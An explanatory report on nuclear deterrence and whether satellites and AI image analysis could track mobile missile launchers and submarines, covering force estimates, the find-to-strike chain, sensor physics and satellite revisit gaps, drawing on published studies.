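# Tracking mobile missiles and submarines with satellites and AI

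## Why nuclear forces move and hide, and what an attacker would need to know

Nine states own nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Most keep at least part of their arsenal on vehicles or submarines, so that an enemy would have to find those weapons before it could destroy the whole arsenal. Satellites now photograph much of the Earth's surface every day, and software can sort the pictures faster than human analysts, which has led strategists to ask how long hiding will keep working. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) argue that a combination of new technologies, including small satellites and machine learning, could allow persistent tracking of mobile missiles and submarines, which would weaken deterrence and set off an arms race. They add that the same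 technologies could also help the side that hides, by giving it new ways to deceive the searcher and better warning of an attack.

### Second strike, counterforce and the disarming strike

Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on the ability to launch a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that as long as both sides can still do unacceptable damage after being hit, "a first strike would be suicidal".

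Counterforce is attack aimed at an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. The targets are missiles, submarines, bombers and warhead storage sites. A partial counterforce attack only reduces the retaliation that follows. A disarming strike, which strategists sometimes call a "splendid first strike", leaves the victim unable to retaliate at a level the attacker fears (how many surviving weapons are enough to deter is a separate dispute). A disarming strike requires far more intelligence than a partial attack. The attacker has to locate nearly every target at the same moment, because a launcher that escapes the opening salvo can fire while the attacker is still looking for it.

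Lalwani lists two other ways to take away a rival's ability to strike back. An attacker could disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival fires. Neither requires knowing where each weapon is, though good defences would also let an attacker who targets the weapons miss a few more of them.

### Hardness and uncertainty

Land-based missiles survive either by moving or by sitting in hardened silos. A silo is an underground tube of concrete and steel with a heavy lid. Its position is known, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, use commercial satellite pictures to report which individual silos Russia has begun to rebuild. To destroy the missile inside, an attacker has to explode a warhead close enough to crush the structure. Silos protect less well as weapons become more accurate and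 when one missile carries several warheads that can each hit a different target. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, note that one such missile can threaten the missiles in up to ten silos. Leaders who depend on silos may therefore feel pressed to fire early in a crisis.

States usually respond to that pressure by keeping missiles on high alert, with warheads mounted and crews on duty. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*, the roughly 400 American silo missiles can be launched within minutes. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

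Mobile launchers (vehicles that carry, raise and fire ballistic missiles) and missile submarines (nuclear-powered submarines that carry long-range ballistic missiles) have nothing like a silo's armour. They are protected because an attacker doesn't know where they are. Even an accurate weapon is useless against a truck without its coordinates, unless the attacker has enough warheads to blanket every place the truck might be. A silo's protection weakens gradually as the attacker's missiles improve, but a mobile launcher or submarine can lose its protection as soon as it is found, and a launcher is then easy to destroy.

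### Life on the road and under water

Launchers spend most of their time in garrison, a fenced base with garages, workshops and barracks. In a crisis they disperse. Each drives out with command, security and supply vehicles, moves between shelters or patches of cover, and stops at a firing position, where the crew can raise and launch the missile. Newer launchers need so many support vehicles that some of Russia's rebuilt garrisons still lack room for them all, and Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia parks the overflow in the open under camouflage nets.

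Countries have several reasons not to keep their mobile missiles dispersed all year. Driving wears out vehicles and missiles and exhausts crews. It also exposes warheads to accident and theft, and a rival could easily mistake permanent dispersal for preparation to attack. There is no good public figure for how many launchers are in the field at a given time, because force tables give only total launchers.

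Some states must also bring warheads to their missiles, because they store the two apart. According to the blog post *cmpr 2024 thoughts* (2024), a commentary on the Pentagon's yearly report about the Chinese military, China kept most of its stockpile in a central store before its present build-up, sometimes hundreds of miles from the missile bases. To go onto a war footing, it would have had to alert the storage units, take the warheads out, load them on trucks and drive them to the bases. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think that China still keeps nearly all its warheads separate from their launchers, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that perhaps 34 of about 620 are with operational forces. Even a perfectly hidden launcher can't contribute to a second strike until its warhead arrives.

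A missile submarine is in port, in transit or on patrol. In port it lies at a pier or in a dry dock, at a location rivals know. In transit it crosses coastal water and sometimes a strait, where an enemy can wait for it. On patrol it moves slowly and quietly, stays submerged for weeks or months, and listens for orders while transmitting almost nothing. It is fully concealed only on patrol, and at any given time part of the fleet is in port or in transit.

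The United Kingdom has only one missile submarine at sea, with about 40 warheads aboard. It has three others, one of which is in overhaul, and no other nuclear force. Delays to refits have stretched patrols from some 60–70 days in the 1970s to 150–200 days in recent years, and Kristensen and Korda suggest that the longer patrols may have contributed to operating errors, accidents and personnel problems. The United States has 14 missile submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* assumes that two are in overhaul, and one or two of the other 12 are usually in some form of maintenance. How continuously China's submarines patrol is uncertain. Kristensen and Korda describe the patrols as near-continuous, but a 2026 survey of China's forces that they wrote with colleagues calls them "intermittent".

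A surprise attack in peacetime would therefore catch many launchers and submarines at their bases. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* argues for keeping American silos because, without them, an enemy could destroy bombers and submarines at their bases with relatively few weapons. Heritage is a conservative think tank making a case for a weapons programme, but it is right about bases, since several submarines in one port can be hit as a single target. The attacker would still be in danger from submarines at sea. An American submarine on patrol carries up to 20 missiles with four or five warheads each on average, or 80 to 100 warheads in total. The chance to catch forces at their bases also exists mainly before a crisis, when a state has the least reason to start a nuclear war, because launchers and submarines leave once a crisis begins.

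### Who relies on what

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. These estimates combine Russia's mobile and silo missiles of the same type, so the separate mobile figures come from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), which lists 18 mobile Topol-M missiles and 180 of the newer mobile Yars. *Current status*, an independent tally for the same month, has the same mobile figures.

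| State | Land-based missiles | Missile submarines | Nuclear-capable aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 400 in silos, none mobile | 14 | 65 bombers, plus fighters |
| Russia | 198 mobile and 126 in silos (intercontinental) | 13 | 60 bombers, plus shorter-range aircraft |
| China | 132 mobile intercontinental; 300 mobile intermediate-range, a third of them with a nuclear role; about 343 silo launchers | 6 | 20 bombers |
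| United Kingdom | none | 4 | none |
| France | none | 4 | 50 |
| India | 88 launchers | 3 | 48 |
| Pakistan | 126 launchers | none | 36 |
| North Korea | number uncertain | none operational | none listed |
| Israel | 50 launchers | none with ballistic missiles | about 50 |

Hiding on land matters most to Russia and China. About six in ten of Russia's intercontinental missiles are on vehicles. China has lately put more effort into silos, and the Pentagon believes it has loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. The United States has no mobile launchers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in the same interview as Lalwani, attributes this choice to politics, saying Americans would not accept nuclear missiles on their roads. Britain relies entirely on submarines for a second strike, and France almost entirely.

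All these numbers are estimates, and they are becoming less certain. New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia exchanged data on their long-range forces, expired in February 2026, and Russia had stopped supplying data well before that. This is as much a problem for a would-be attacker as for scholars, because an attacker who has found 190 launchers needs to know whether that is all of them or whether there are eight more.

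### From finding to striking

To destroy a mobile target an attacker has to complete a chain of six steps.

1. Find. A sensor has to record something that could be a launcher or a submarine.
2. Identify. An analyst or a program has to decide that the object is the real thing and not a lorry, a fishing boat or a decoy (an object or signal made to be mistaken for the real one). Even a correct answer may be incomplete. China's DF-26 intermediate-range missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so a picture of its launcher leaves open which kind it carries.
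3. Track. The attacker has to keep hold of the object as it moves. A track is an unbroken series of observations assigned to the same object, and if the series breaks, the next vehicle seen nearby may be a different one.
4. Pass the position to a weapon. Someone has to authorise the strike and send current coordinates to a missile or aircraft within reach. A leader also has to believe them. Lalwani doubts that an American president would accept without question an AI system's assurance that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon.
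5. Strike. The weapon has to arrive while the target is still close enough to the aim point to be destroyed.
6. Check the result. A sensor has to look again, or the attacker will not know whether to fire a second time.

Suppose a satellite photographs a mobile missile launcher at the edge of a wood at 10:00. By 10:10 software has flagged the vehicle and an analyst has confirmed it, and by 10:15 a missile crew has the coordinates. The launcher drives off at 10:20, but the next satellite is not due until 11:00, so the attacker does not see it leave. At 10:45 the missile lands exactly where the crew aimed it. The launcher survives because tracking failed, although every other step worked. It would also have survived if trees had covered it at 10:00, if the software had labelled it a timber lorry, if approval had taken until noon, or if the missile had failed in flight. If the attacker does not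 look again and counts the launcher as destroyed, it can still fire.

The weakest steps limit an attacker's chance of success the most. If each of the five steps up to the strike succeeds nine times in ten, and failures are independent, the attacker destroys the launcher 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). If tracking succeeds only three times in ten, the figure falls to about 20 per cent, and making the other four steps perfect would raise it only to 30. Sharper satellite pictures, or faster software to analyse them, may therefore change the outcome a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether they improve the weakest step.

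### Warning and targeting

Satellites are used for both strategic warning and targeting, which are easy to confuse. Strategic warning is evidence that a state is preparing its forces, such as trucks at a warhead store, empty garages, or more submarines leaving port than usual. Targeting requires the current position of each weapon. Suppose a six-hour-old picture of a garrison shows nine of twelve garages open and empty. The picture is excellent warning, but it is useless for targeting the nine launchers that have gone because it shows only the place they left.

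Old images and patchy coverage can be enough for warning because it relies on watching places that do not move. Kristensen and colleagues draw much of their account of China's arsenal from commercial satellite images of bases, silo fields and possible underground storage. Their success is good evidence that a state can no longer build nuclear infrastructure unnoticed, but it does little to show that anyone can track a launcher as it drives overnight.

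Attack warning is different because it comes only after launch. Fetter and Sankaran describe infrared satellites that detect the hot exhaust of ballistic missiles. The warning can give a state on high alert time to launch its own missiles before the incoming warheads land.

Strategic warning can sometimes be enough for targeting. An attacker who sees the first warhead trucks start moving could strike while most launchers are still at known locations, and would then have little need to track any in the field. This danger is greatest for a state whose warheads have a long way to travel, and it gives such a state a reason to keep some warheads on missiles in peacetime, as China may have begun to do.

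Once the forces have left their bases, an attacker's success depends on the six steps. The open question is which of these steps satellites and AI strengthen, and by how much. The answer may differ between a truck on a road and a submarine under the sea. The search on land begins with what a satellite can physically detect from several hundred kilometres up.

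## How satellites detect vehicles on the ground

A satellite can detect a launcher from the sunlight it reflects, the heat it gives off, the radar pulses that bounce off it or the radio signals its crew transmits. Radar satellites work in two modes, one that makes pictures and one that picks out moving vehicles, so there are five kinds of sensor in all. The sensors fail under different conditions, so an attacker would have to combine several to follow one launcher through a whole day.

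### Optical cameras

An optical reconnaissance satellite is a telescope that points down. Its mirror focuses sunlight from the ground onto an electronic detector, and the output is a photograph. The size of the mirror limits the detail. Light spreads slightly as it passes through any opening, an effect known as diffraction, so two points on the ground that lie too close together merge into one blur. The smallest separation a telescope can resolve is roughly:

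resolution ≈ 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror diameter

Green light has a wavelength of about 0.00000055 metres. For a mirror 2.4 metres across at a height of 500 km, the formula gives 1.22 × 0.00000055 × 500,000 ÷ 2.4, or about 0.14 metres. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, stays above one point on the equator and could in principle watch a region continuously, but the same mirror there resolves only about 10 metres. A launcher 20 metres long would be only about twice the size of the smallest detail the mirror could resolve, so it would look like any other large lorry. Resolving 0.14 metres from that height would require a mirror about 170 metres across. These figures assume perfect optics, and haze, vibration and turbulent air make real pictures worse.

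Intelligence analysts use the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS) to grade images from 0 to 9 by the tasks each image supports. IEEE's *Image Interpretability Rating Scale* (2022) sets out separate versions for visible, radar, infrared and multispectral images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide* lists distinguishing an open sliding roof from a closed one on a garage at a mobile-missile base as a level 4 task. At level 5, an analyst can detect the launchers and support vehicles of the SS-25, a Russian road-mobile missile. Level 5 corresponds to a resolution of 0.75 to 1.2 metres, according to a Wikipedia table republished on Wikiwand. Commercial cameras already do better, and Fetter and Sankaran give 0.5 metres for the SkySat satellites of the American company Planet. However, both tasks concern missile bases, where an analyst already expects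 to find launchers. A launcher beside an unfamiliar wood is much harder to identify.

Sharper images also cover less ground, because a detector has a fixed number of pixels and each one captures a smaller area. Planet's Dove satellites photograph the whole Earth every day, but each pixel covers a 4-metre square, so a launcher appears about five pixels long and one pixel wide.

Cloud and darkness are a more serious limit. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that optical satellites can observe land only about 30 per cent of the time, and much less in some places and seasons. Using hourly weather records for 2021, they found that two American submarine bases and two bomber bases were all in daylight and reasonably clear of cloud at the same time for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours. They conclude that even continuous optical coverage should not seriously threaten nuclear forces. This is persuasive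 for a disarming strike but much less so for strategic warning, since one clear morning can be enough to show that the garages are empty. The side that is hiding can also wait for cloud before it moves. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets SAR Electro Optical and AI Fusion* (2026) notes that adversaries often did this.

A photograph shows where a vehicle is but usually reveals little about where it is going. Some cameras, however, record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a moving car appears as a row of copies in different colours. *Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (2024) describes how to find cars, boats and aircraft this way in Planet's pictures. The resolution of those pictures limits the method to objects moving at about 20 metres per second (72 km/h) or faster, and a heavy launcher in convoy would normally drive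 more slowly.

### Infrared

Thermal infrared cameras record the heat that objects radiate, so they work without sunlight. In their images, a running engine or warm exhaust stands out against cold ground. Objects at everyday temperatures radiate most strongly at wavelengths around 10 micrometres, about 18 times longer than green light. The diffraction limit grows in proportion to wavelength, so the 2.4-metre mirror that resolves 0.14 metres in visible light resolves only about 2.5 metres at 10 micrometres. At that resolution, analysts can detect a warm vehicle but can seldom identify its type.

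Cloud blocks thermal infrared much as it blocks visible light. Thermal sensors also have trouble detecting a vehicle that is about as warm as its surroundings. A launcher approaches that temperature after several hours with its engine off. Around sunrise and sunset, objects that were warmer than their surroundings become cooler, and vice versa, so even an uncovered vehicle can be hard to distinguish from the background.

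Infrared sensors are far better at detecting the hot exhaust of a missile launch, and small satellites can now do this too. Fetter and Sankaran cite microsatellites whose infrared cameras need no deep cooling and have detected rocket plumes. The flash reveals the launcher's position, but only after the missile has gone. That helps an attacker hunting launchers that might reload, as in a conventional war. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007), a study of satellites the Pentagon then hoped to build, includes a scenario in which an infrared satellite detects a launch and passes the location to a radar satellite, which has to find the launcher before it drives away. The study assumes that the crew leaves within five minutes, after which the launcher can't be distinguished with certainty from other vehicles in the area.

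### Radar imaging

Radar satellites transmit microwaves and record the echoes, so they work equally well by day and night. The microwaves also pass through cloud, although heavy rain or snow can spoil the result. For these reasons, Fetter and Sankaran regard radar as indispensable for persistently tracking mobile forces.

Wavelength again limits the detail a satellite can resolve. A typical imaging radar uses waves about 3 centimetres long, more than 50,000 times the wavelength of green light. To resolve details 1 metre across from 1,000 km away, an ordinary radar would need an antenna about 30 km long. The smaller of the two antennas that the Congressional Budget Office considered is 16 metres long, and its beam is nearly 2 km wide at the ground.

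Radar imaging solves this problem with the satellite's own movement. As the satellite flies along at about 7.5 km per second, it sends out thousands of pulses a second and stores the strength and timing of every echo. The delay before an echo returns gives the distance to the patch of ground that produced it. Many patches lie at the same distance, and a second measurement separates them. The satellite is approaching the ground ahead of it, which raises the frequency of the echoes from there, and receding from the ground behind it, which lowers the frequency. Each position along the flight path therefore has its own frequency shift. A computer combines all the echoes from each patch as if a single antenna, as long as the stretch of orbit from which the satellite collected them, had received them together. That stretch is the synthetic aperture, and its length sets the detail along the direction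 of flight:

aperture length ≈ wavelength × distance ÷ (2 × resolution)

At a distance of 1,000 km, a satellite needs an aperture of 15 km for a resolution of 1 metre, which it flies in two seconds. For a resolution of 0.1 metres, it needs an aperture of 150 km, which it flies in about twenty seconds.

Detail in the other direction, away from the flight path, depends on how precisely the radar can time an echo. Two objects at slightly different distances produce two echoes, and a long, plain pulse would smear them together. A very short pulse would separate them but carry too little energy. Engineers therefore transmit a longer pulse that sweeps through a range of frequencies, and compress its echo afterwards by computer. The width of the sweep is the bandwidth, and the finest separation the radar can measure is:

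range resolution ≈ speed of light ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

A radar with a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz has a resolution of 15 centimetres along the line from the satellite to the target. The resolution along the ground is somewhat coarser because the beam arrives at a slant.

Small commercial radar satellites can now take pictures at resolutions much finer than 1 metre, which the Congressional Budget Office called the state of the art for civilian radar satellites in 2007. According to eoPortal's *Umbra SAR Constellation*, a satellite from the American company Umbra weighs about 70 kg, uses a bandwidth of 1.2 gigahertz and offers pictures at 25 centimetres, and in 2023 the company produced one at 16 centimetres. A standard scene measures only 5 km by 5 km. Like a camera, a radar covers less area when it captures finer detail. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that nine radar satellites could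 image about 600,000 square kilometres of North Korea and its surroundings in a day at 1 metre, but only about 5,500 square kilometres at 0.1 metres. A searcher who needs the finer resolution to recognise a launcher must therefore already know roughly where to point the radar.

A moving vehicle can appear in the wrong place in the image. The computer works out a vehicle's position along the flight path from its frequency shift, and a vehicle driving towards the satellite adds a shift of its own. At a distance of 1,000 km, a lorry approaching at 5 metres per second appears about 670 metres from its true position, which can put it in a lake or a field. Motion also smears the image, since the exposure lasts for seconds. A lorry travelling at 10 metres per second covers 20 metres during a two-second exposure and 200 metres during a twenty-second one, so the finest settings, which need the longest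 exposures, are the least suitable for moving vehicles.

Even a sharp radar image of a parked vehicle is hard to interpret. Brightness depends on how a surface scatters microwaves, not on its colour. Smooth tarmac reflects the pulse away from the satellite and looks black, while a corner where two metal plates meet can look very bright. Tall objects appear to lean towards the radar because their tops are closer to it, and the same lorry can look quite different after turning a few degrees. Analysts cope partly by comparing images of a place taken from the same angle on different days to see what has changed. This makes it easy to find a new bright object in a clearing, but identifying the object is much harder.

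### Moving-target radar

Moving-target radar makes use of the frequency shift that spoils a radar image. An echo from an approaching vehicle comes back at a slightly higher frequency than the pulse, and an echo from a receding vehicle at a slightly lower one. This is the Doppler shift, familiar from the changing pitch of a passing siren. Its size is:

Doppler shift = 2 × speed towards the radar ÷ wavelength

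For a lorry that approaches at 10 metres per second and a wavelength of 3 centimetres, the shift is about 670 hertz.

A Doppler shift of 670 hertz is easy to measure but difficult to separate from the ground's echoes, because the ground moves at about 15,000 miles per hour relative to the satellite, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Engineers call the unwanted echoes from soil, trees and buildings clutter. A computer can't simply subtract the clutter, because its Doppler shift varies across the width of the beam. The ground at the beam's front edge approaches the satellite faster than the ground at its rear edge. With a 16-metre antenna in low orbit, this difference in speed is about 14 metres per second, or 7 on either side of the middle. The echo of a lorry driving at 5 metres per second therefore has the same frequency as the echo of motionless ground a little further forward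 in the beam, and the ground's echo is usually stronger.

A radar's minimum detectable speed is the slowest speed at which it can reliably separate a vehicle from clutter. A longer antenna lowers this speed by narrowing the beam, which reduces the spread of ground speeds within it. With the larger antenna in the Congressional Budget Office's study, which is 25 metres long, the spread shrinks to about 9 metres per second.

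Signal processing can lower the minimum further. The technique in the study divides the antenna into sections, compares the echoes that reach each section, estimates the statistical pattern of the clutter and subtracts it. In theory this can remove the clutter entirely, but in practice it works best over uniform ground. Towns and coastlines vary too much from one patch to the next, and leaves moving in the wind produce small Doppler shifts. Other traffic can also contaminate the sample used to estimate the clutter, so that the filter removes the targets along with the background.

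The Congressional Budget Office concluded that satellite radars with 40-square-metre antennas would need processing close to its theoretical best to detect vehicles moving at less than about 20 miles per hour (32 km/h). Under its cautious assumption about processing, these satellites could observe a vehicle moving at 5 metres per second in North Korea for only 1 to 7 per cent of the time, depending on how many satellites there were. Nine satellites with 100-square-metre antennas could observe it for 19 per cent of the time. Under the optimistic assumption, even the smaller antennas could readily detect vehicles moving at 4 metres per second. The office had no data to show which assumption was more accurate, and expected the answer to vary with the terrain.

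Detection depends on a vehicle's direction as well as its speed, because the radar responds only to motion towards or away from it. A lorry crossing the radar's line of sight at 60 km/h produces no useful shift. For a vehicle heading in a random direction, the speed towards or away from the radar is on average 64 per cent of its actual speed, and less if the satellite is high in the sky. The radar can therefore lose a launcher at one bend in a winding road and detect it again at the next.

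The operator receives a set of dots on a map, each with a position and a speed. A dot may be a launcher, a bus or a combine harvester. The Congressional Budget Office set its detection threshold so that the radar would catch 95 per cent of vehicles and produce about one false dot in every four scans. False dots are therefore a minor problem compared with real dots from ordinary traffic.

Newer designs have detected vehicles moving slower than the 20-mph limit. According to Fetter and Sankaran, Canada's RADARSAT-2, with an antenna of about 20 square metres, used novel algorithms to detect passenger cars at speeds as low as 8 km/h (5 mph). This shows that good processing can make up for a small antenna. But a demonstration gives less assurance than meeting the Congressional Budget Office's standard, which requires 95 per cent detection of vehicles heading in any direction.

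Another approach uses several satellites together. If two radar satellites fly one behind the other, 50 metres apart, the second passes each point about 7 thousandths of a second after the first. Motionless ground returns the same echo to both. A vehicle approaching at 1 metre per second moves 7 millimetres in that time, which shortens the echo's round trip by nearly half a wavelength, a difference that a computer can measure. The method misses vehicles at certain speeds, because the round trip changes by exactly one wavelength and the vehicle seems to stand still. The operators must also know the distance between the satellites very precisely. *Performance Analysis of a Space-Based GMTI Radar System Using Separated Spacecraft Interferometry* (Hacker, Sedwick and Miller, 2000) analyses a radar based on this principle. Umbra launched its first pair of satellites for joint imaging in 2023,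 and eoPortal lists moving-target detection among the intended uses.

Cheap satellites can be deployed in large numbers, which lets operators observe the same road more often and from more directions, but each radar is no more powerful than before. The area that a moving-target radar can search in a given time depends on its transmitting power multiplied by the area of its antenna. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that this product is about ten times smaller for the small satellites of the Finnish company ICEYE than for RADARSAT-2, and about a hundred times smaller than for the designs of 2007. Military tracking of vehicles from orbit has moved beyond research. C4ISRNET's *Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target tracking mission* (2025) reports that the technology is more mature for ground vehicles than for aircraft.

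### When the launcher stops

None of these improvements helps detect a parked launcher. Its echo has the same Doppler shift as the ground beneath it, so the processing that removes the ground's echo removes the launcher's too. Since launchers spend most of their time stationary even after they disperse, moving-target radar alone would miss them for most of the day.

An attacker therefore has to alternate between the two radar modes. While the launcher drives, moving-target radar follows it as a dot. When the dot disappears, the radar switches to imaging the area around its last position. If the launcher was moving at 5 metres per second and the switch takes a minute, it must be within 300 metres of that position, well inside a single 5-km scene. An analyst or a program then has to find the vehicle in the image and decide whether it is the one that made the dot. The radar then has to keep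 checking that the launcher is still there, and switch back to moving-target mode when it leaves.

The same antenna can image a scene and search for moving targets, but it cannot do both equally well at once. Imaging holds the beam on one small scene for seconds, while moving-target search sweeps it across thousands of square kilometres and returns to each place every few seconds or minutes. Observing one launcher therefore leaves the operator less time for the others.

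The handover can go wrong in several ways. A dot may disappear because the launcher has stopped, but also because it has turned across the line of sight, slowed below the minimum detectable speed or driven behind a hill. A launcher moving at 2 metres per second is hard for both modes to handle, since it may be too slow to stand out from clutter, yet it moves 4 metres during even a two-second exposure, enough to blur its outline. In his 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald modelled the tracking of mobile launchers by radar satellites. He found that 50 or more satellites could track them, but that several countermeasures that are cheap or already available would defeat the tracking.

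### Radio interception

The fifth sensor is a radio receiver, which picks up transmissions from the ground without sending any signals of its own. Several satellites with receivers can together locate a transmitter. If two satellites receive the same signal at slightly different times, the difference places the transmitter somewhere along a curve on the map. A third satellite adds a second curve, and the transmitter lies where the curves cross. Radio waves travel 30 metres in a ten-millionth of a second, so even very good clocks leave an error of tens of metres or more.

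Satellites can intercept a vehicle's radio transmissions through cloud, at night, and whether the vehicle is parked or moving. A receiver 500 km up covers a huge area because it has a line of sight to transmitters more than 2,000 km away. Companies already use small satellites with such receivers to monitor the radio spectrum and track ships.

Radio interception fails when a launcher's crew stays silent. A launcher can receive orders without transmitting, and a crew that has to report can send a very short burst or use a buried cable. Fetter and Sankaran say that satellites might locate and track mobile nuclear forces if those forces have distinctive radio emissions. But a convoy that uses the same radios as every other army unit reveals only that some army unit is there. Interception is therefore most useful for giving a camera or an imaging radar a small area to examine.

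### How high to fly

A higher satellite can observe more of the Earth at once, and it moves more slowly, which makes slow vehicles easier to separate from clutter. It also spends less time in the Earth's shadow, where it runs on batteries. The Congressional Budget Office calculates that a satellite at 1,000 km passes through the shadow about 4,400 times a year, while one at 10,000 km does so about 500 times.

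A higher orbit weakens the signal a satellite receives. A camera's resolution worsens in direct proportion to distance, but a radar's echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the pulse spreads out on the way down and the echo spreads out again on the way back. At twice the distance, the radar receives one-sixteenth as much. When a radar searches a wide area, its searching power falls only with the square of the distance, because a beam from higher up covers more ground at once. Even so, the Congressional Budget Office calculates that a moving-target radar at 10,000 km needs 100 times the power, or 100 times the antenna area, of an equivalent radar at 1,000 km. By the same rule, a radar in geostationary orbit would need roughly 1,300 times as much as the one at 1,000 km.

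Large antennas are hard to build in space because an electronically steered antenna at these wavelengths has to stay flat to within 2 millimetres along its whole length while sunlight and shadow alternately heat and cool it. At the time of the 2007 study, a Pentagon research agency hoped eventually to put a 300-metre-long antenna in a medium orbit, roughly 5,000 to 15,000 km up. The Congressional Budget Office left such orbits out of its comparison because it thought the engineering was too uncertain.

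A higher orbit lets a radar satellite image a wider strip of ground, but usually in too little detail to find vehicles. In *MEO SAR* (2019), Matar, Rodriguez-Cassola and colleagues compared a satellite at 693 km with one at 5,952 km. The higher satellite could image a strip about four times as wide, but imaging the whole strip at the same power and resolution reduced its sensitivity by a factor of about 30. They recommend such orbits mainly for pictures with a resolution of tens of metres, which suit the study of sea ice or soil moisture. A missile launcher could fit inside a single pixel of such a picture. They add that a high satellite could image a narrow strip in fine detail with modestly more power, but it would need a larger antenna the higher it flew. For 5-metre resolution from above 15,000 km, the antenna would have to be more than 30 metres in size.

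The United States has chosen low orbit for its planned moving-target radars, according to Defense Daily's *Space Based GMTI Radar Satellites to be in Low Earth Orbit*. A satellite in low orbit gets strong echoes and sharp pictures, but it passes over any one place within minutes.

| Sensor | Cloud and rain | Night | Stationary vehicle | Moving vehicle | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical camera | Cloud blocks it | No | Yes, in the open | Position at one moment; motion only at high speed | Best of the five, at resolutions well below 1 metre |
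| Thermal infrared | Cloud blocks it | Yes | Only if warmer or colder than its surroundings | Yes, from engine heat | Weak, because pictures are coarse |
| Radar imaging | Works, except in heavy rain or snow | Yes | Yes, in the open | Appears blurred and in the wrong place | Fair to good at 0.25 metres or finer, but hard to interpret |
| Moving-target radar | Works, except in heavy rain or snow | Yes | No | Yes, above a minimum speed towards or away from the radar | Very weak: a dot with a speed |
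| Radio interception | Works | Yes | Only while it transmits | Only while it transmits | Good if the signal is distinctive, otherwise weak |

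## Gaps between satellite passes and how fast a position goes stale

A satellite in low orbit can observe a given road for only a few minutes at a time. At a height of 1,000 km it circles the Earth every 105 minutes, and the road is below its horizon for most of each orbit. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) calculates the length of a pass for the radars that the Pentagon was then planning. Such a radar could detect a vehicle up to 2,800 km away, so its circle of view would span 44 degrees of the Earth's circumference and take 44/360 of an orbit, or about 13 minutes, to pass over a launcher.

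The longest possible pass lasts thirteen minutes. If the satellite flies to one side of the launcher, only the edge of the circle crosses the launcher and the pass is shorter. An imaging radar has even less time because it can't image the ground straight ahead, straight behind or straight down. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that its average pass over North Korea lasts about five minutes. The Earth turns 26 degrees during each orbit, so the satellite's next path crosses the equator about 2,900 km further west. After a few orbits, the launcher is out of reach until later in the day.

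### What sets the revisit gap

The revisit gap is the time during which no suitable satellite can observe a given place. More satellites shorten it, but each addition helps less than the one before, because its passes increasingly overlap with those of satellites already in orbit. The Congressional Budget Office simulated constellations (groups of satellites that work together) of many sizes and fitted a curve to the results. For pictures at 1-metre resolution, averaged over latitudes between 60 degrees north and south, the curve is:

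share of time in view = 1 − e^(−0.0158 × number of satellites)

Nine satellites have a given place in view 13 per cent of the time, and 21 satellites have it in view 28 per cent of the time. It takes about 150 satellites to reach 90 per cent.

The arrangement of the orbits also affects the wait for a picture. The table gives the average time from a request, made at a random moment, until a satellite is in position to take the picture. All three constellations use radars with 40-square-metre antennas.

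| Constellation | Wait at 1 metre, average for 60° N to 60° S | Wait at 1 metre, North Korea | Wait at 0.1 metres, North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 satellites in 5 orbital planes | 45 minutes | 26 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 9 satellites in 3 orbital planes | 36 minutes | 11 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 21 satellites in 7 orbital planes | 7 minutes | 4 minutes | 13 minutes |

Going from five satellites to nine saves only nine minutes on average, because the nine share three orbital planes and their passes come close together. At some latitudes, the five satellites respond faster than the nine.

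The waits are longer for finer pictures because the satellite can reach only a narrower strip of ground, called the swath, on each pass. Ground that the beam strikes at a shallow angle returns an echo strong enough for a coarse picture but too weak for a fine one. A satellite taking 0.1-metre pictures can therefore use only the steeper part of its view.

Passes last longer at higher orbits. If a sensor can work down to 10 degrees above the horizon, an overhead pass lasts about 7 minutes at 500 km, 13 minutes at 1,000 km and nearly two hours at 10,000 km. These longer passes make higher orbits appealing, despite the enormous radars they would need.

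Inclination, the angle between the orbit and the equator, determines which latitudes a satellite covers best. The Congressional Budget Office chose 53 degrees, which gave the best imaging coverage at about 35 degrees north and south and very little beyond 70. A steeper orbit improves coverage of the far north but reduces it nearer the equator. Civilian radar satellites mostly fly almost over the poles, so they cover the whole globe and pass each place at the same time of day. This helps scientists compare crops from month to month, but the satellites spend less time over any one country in the middle latitudes.

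For moving-target radar, the gap also depends on the vehicle's speed, because a satellite overhead can't detect a vehicle unless it can distinguish it from the ground. With nine satellites, the average wait to detect a vehicle driving at 18 km/h in North Korea was 151 minutes under cautious assumptions about signal processing and 8 minutes under optimistic ones.

### From a gap to an area

When a satellite loses sight of a launcher, the attacker still knows where it was. After that the launcher could be anywhere it has had time to reach. If it can drive in any direction, the possible positions fill a circle:

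radius = speed × time

area = π × speed² × time²

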